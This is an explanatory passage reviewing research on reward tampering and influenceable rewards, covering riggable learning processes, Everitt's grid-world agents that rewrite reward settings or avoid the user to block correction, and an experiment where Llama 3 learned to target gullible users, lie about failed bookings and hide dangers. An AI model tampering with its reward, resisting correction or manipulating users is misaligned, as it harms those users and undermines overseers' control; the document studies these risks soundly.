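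Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because evidence about a fixed fact can't be expected to move the average in a known direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the two processes have the same best policies, so the chess player would still make the swap. The matching rewards can also be strange. In the second row of the table, for example, the matching process would assign 1.5X − 0.5Y when both raters favour X.

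### Choices that are worse by every candidate reward

Now suppose that asking A costs 1 point, whichever goal applies.

| | Score by goal X | Score by goal Y | Goal adopted | Reward the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask A | 9 | 3 | X | 9 |
| Ask B | 10 | 4 | Y | 4 |

Asking B is better under both goals, but the agent still asks A because 9 is more than 4. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty and prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it.

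The proof sets a threshold for each candidate reward, between the best score the worse policy can get and the worst score the better policy can get. Here the thresholds could be 9.5 for X and 3.5 for Y. The better policy's value is above the average threshold for the rewards it leads to, and the worse policy's value is below its own average. If the process is unriggable, both policies have the same average threshold, so the better policy has the higher value and the agent chooses it. In the rater example, the average is 9.5 for asking A and 3.5 for asking B, so the worse policy can get 9 by asking A while the better policy gets 4 by asking B.

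With its actual rewards, a riggable process does not always lead the agent to choose an action that every candidate reward ranks below another. The theorem is that someone could always relabel the candidate rewards, in a way that preserves mixtures of them, so that it would. The proof starts from the last point at which two actions lead to different expected rewards. It relabels the rewards so that each one scores the first action 1 point below the second. Under the new labels, the reward expected after the first action gives that action 1 point, and the reward expected after the second action gives the second action 0. The agent therefore takes the first action, although every candidate reward ranks it lower.

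### Using the answer people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope over the next hour can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

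The researchers tested this in a small grid world, where an agent can ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward gives 10 for collecting money, the doctor's reward gives 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. Until it asks, the standard agent gives each reward half weight. The counterfactual agent uses the answer its mother would give, which the researchers treat as correct.

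| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother says banker, father says doctor | walks to its mother to hear the answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both say doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| each equally likely to say either, independently | asks its father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
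| both agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | asks its father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent avoids asking because the answer would leave it with the less rewarding career. By its own calculation, which still gives the banker's reward half weight, it earns 4.9.

The remedy requires a default policy and a way to work out what people would have said under it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Most changes that developers make during a run are modifications of this kind, so developers would have to settle a great deal in advance to avoid the problem.

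### Planning for the current reward or the future one

Another approach is to change how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward from the implemented one, the program that calculates the agent's score. In its example, an agent in a grid world should move diamonds to a goal area, but the implemented reward mistakenly gives points for rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

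| What the agent plans for | What it does |
|---|---|
| whatever reward will be in force at each later step | sets the program to pay for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both |
| its current reward, taking into account that a later change would alter its own actions | avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks |
| its current reward, as if its later actions would follow it too | neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
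| the intended reward, using the user as evidence | goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The first agent maximises Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the version of the reward in force at that step. At step k, the second and third agents maximise Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every state with the version in force at step k, so neither gains from a more generous future reward. The second agent still has a reason to prevent corrections, because they would change its later behaviour. The third ignores that effect when it plans, so it has no such reason.

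For these results, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the user has one fixed intended task. The fourth design also needs a correct model of how the user's feedback relates to that task. Without one, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

### When the person's own preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption of a fixed task. In its model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's actions can move a person from one state to another.

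In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the reward for each step is the score Bob gives it at the time, the system does best by converting him whenever it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

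Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose evaluation should count and find a serious weakness in every one. Five of them are:

| Whose evaluation counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| the person's at each moment | it can pay to change the person |
| the person's at the end | earlier objections count for nothing |
| the person's at the start | the system may hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
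| the one the person would have had without the AI | it gives up on helping people improve on that, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| every possible version's, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | often only inaction qualifies |

They compare ordinary training on human feedback to the second rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

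They place Everitt's work under the third rule. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would express the same preference again. This criticism fits Everitt's second agent, which protects its reward, better than his third agent, which adopts each new reward when it arrives.

The disagreement comes partly from the cases each team has in mind. When a reversed sign led OpenAI to reward the worst text in 2019, the developers' intention had not changed, so the corrected reward was clearly the one that should count. If months of flattering answers have led a user to prefer flattery, it is much less clear whether the earlier or the later preference should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome, so the mathematics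 can't determine which preference should count.

### A reward that can change safely

One kind of changing reward is provably harmless. In *reward shaping*, a designer adds an extra reward to the task reward to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward is a difference in potential. A potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, usually a guess at how promising the state is. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the result to potentials that change during a run:

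F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent reached state s at time t and the next state, s′, at time t′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the states have potentials of 2, 5 and 1 when the agent reaches them, followed by a final state with potential 0. The extra rewards are 2.5, −4.1 and −1. Their discounted sum is 2.5 − 3.69 − 0.81 = −2, which is minus the potential of the first state. The potentials in the middle cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

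In Devlin and Kudenko's test, an agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each state got a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it, so the extra reward kept changing. The agent took longer to learn but still found the shortest route.

A judge's revised opinion does not fit this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a retrained reward model replaces the task reward instead of adding to it, so there is no fixed original whose best policy the change could preserve. The guarantee also requires that the potential at the end of an episode not depend on what the agent did, and the usual choice is zero. When a policy answers a prompt, the episode ends with the answer, so the extra rewards add up to −Φ(prompt) for every answer, and GRPO removes that amount when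 it subtracts the group's mean.

Suppose a judge scored a candid answer 6 and a flattering one 8 before retraining, and scores them 8 and 5 afterward. Adding the same number to both old scores can't produce the new ones. A potential that scored finished answers could, but it would break the condition on the final state and lose the guarantee. Potentials can help a policy learn which steps were useful, but by design they can't change which answer is best, and developers usually revise a judge to make that change.

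Researchers have looked for ways around the restriction. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method converts any extra reward of a standard type into a potential, but that researchers later found the conversion can change which policy is best. The researchers who found this proposed shrinking the extra reward so that it no longer affects the result by the end of training.

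A model's judgments can be safe to change during training if they only help the agent find a reward that is determined separately. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images helps set the potential, which keeps improving during training, while a separate task reward depends on whether the agent reached its goal. When a model is trained to write essays, there is usually no such separate reward.

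### Whether ordinary training rewards influence

The agents in these theories choose actions for their effect on later rewards. PPO and GRPO, as developers usually apply them to language models, credit an answer only for its score under the current reward. If an answer leads the developer to retrain the judge in the policy's favour a week later, the update doesn't credit the answer for that. Ordinary training therefore gives a policy no direct incentive to rig the next version of its reward. Everitt and colleagues modelled agents that learn while deployed. They expected many of their results to carry over to systems that collect data and learn in separate phases, but left the details for later work.

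A policy can still increase its reward by influencing people within a single episode. If an answer changes how a person feels before they rate it, the rating includes the effect, and the update reinforces it. Limiting how far ahead a system optimises is therefore only a partial defence. Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and removes the incentive for others, but can also hide long-term harms. For example, clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it.

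A policy can also influence its future reward without any incentive to do so. If a flattering policy drives away users who dislike flattery, those who stay provide the ratings for the next reward model. The next policy would then be trained on a reward that the previous one helped shape. A policy that helps write its own scoring criteria influences its reward more directly.

### Training on feedback from simulated users

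Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment on influence within a conversation, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current policy talked to these users, and the team trained it on the new ratings. The simulated users gave feedback in the same way every round, so the developer's target stayed fixed.

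The team used four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Length | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | 1 turn | to encourage the habit |
| A user asks a political question | 1 turn | to agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 turns | to claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
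| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 turns | to leave out the dangers, so that the user is more likely to try it |

The one-turn cases are familiar reward hacking, since the policy gives users what they already reward. The last case is closest to the theory. Users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the policy's first message changed how the user would score its second. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but argue that a policy could learn to find the few users for whom it is realistic.

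They tested that kind of targeting in the conversations about harmful habits. Only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of their habits, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Tests based on average behaviour can easily miss harm that affects 2% of users.

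The team also tried two defences:

- Mixing in safety data. Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only a little. The policy did better on the standard tests, which could make a developer think the problem had gone.
- Filtering with a judge. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which the judge found harder to recognise.

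Training on paid raters' judgments should give a policy less scope to target vulnerable people, because it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn what works on raters in general. By contrast, a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may have a good deal of information about the user who will rate its answer.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and their reactions depended on the team's instructions. Training on real users' feedback has since caused problems in Meta's experiment with heart reactions, and perhaps in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In both cases the policy may only have learned what users already approved of, so neither is good evidence that a policy changed what users wanted.

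Longer conversations should offer more opportunities for influence. Williams and colleagues optimised over up to 10 turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. However, training was unstable at that length, which they took as a sign that their method was too weak to exploit the extra turns. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve.
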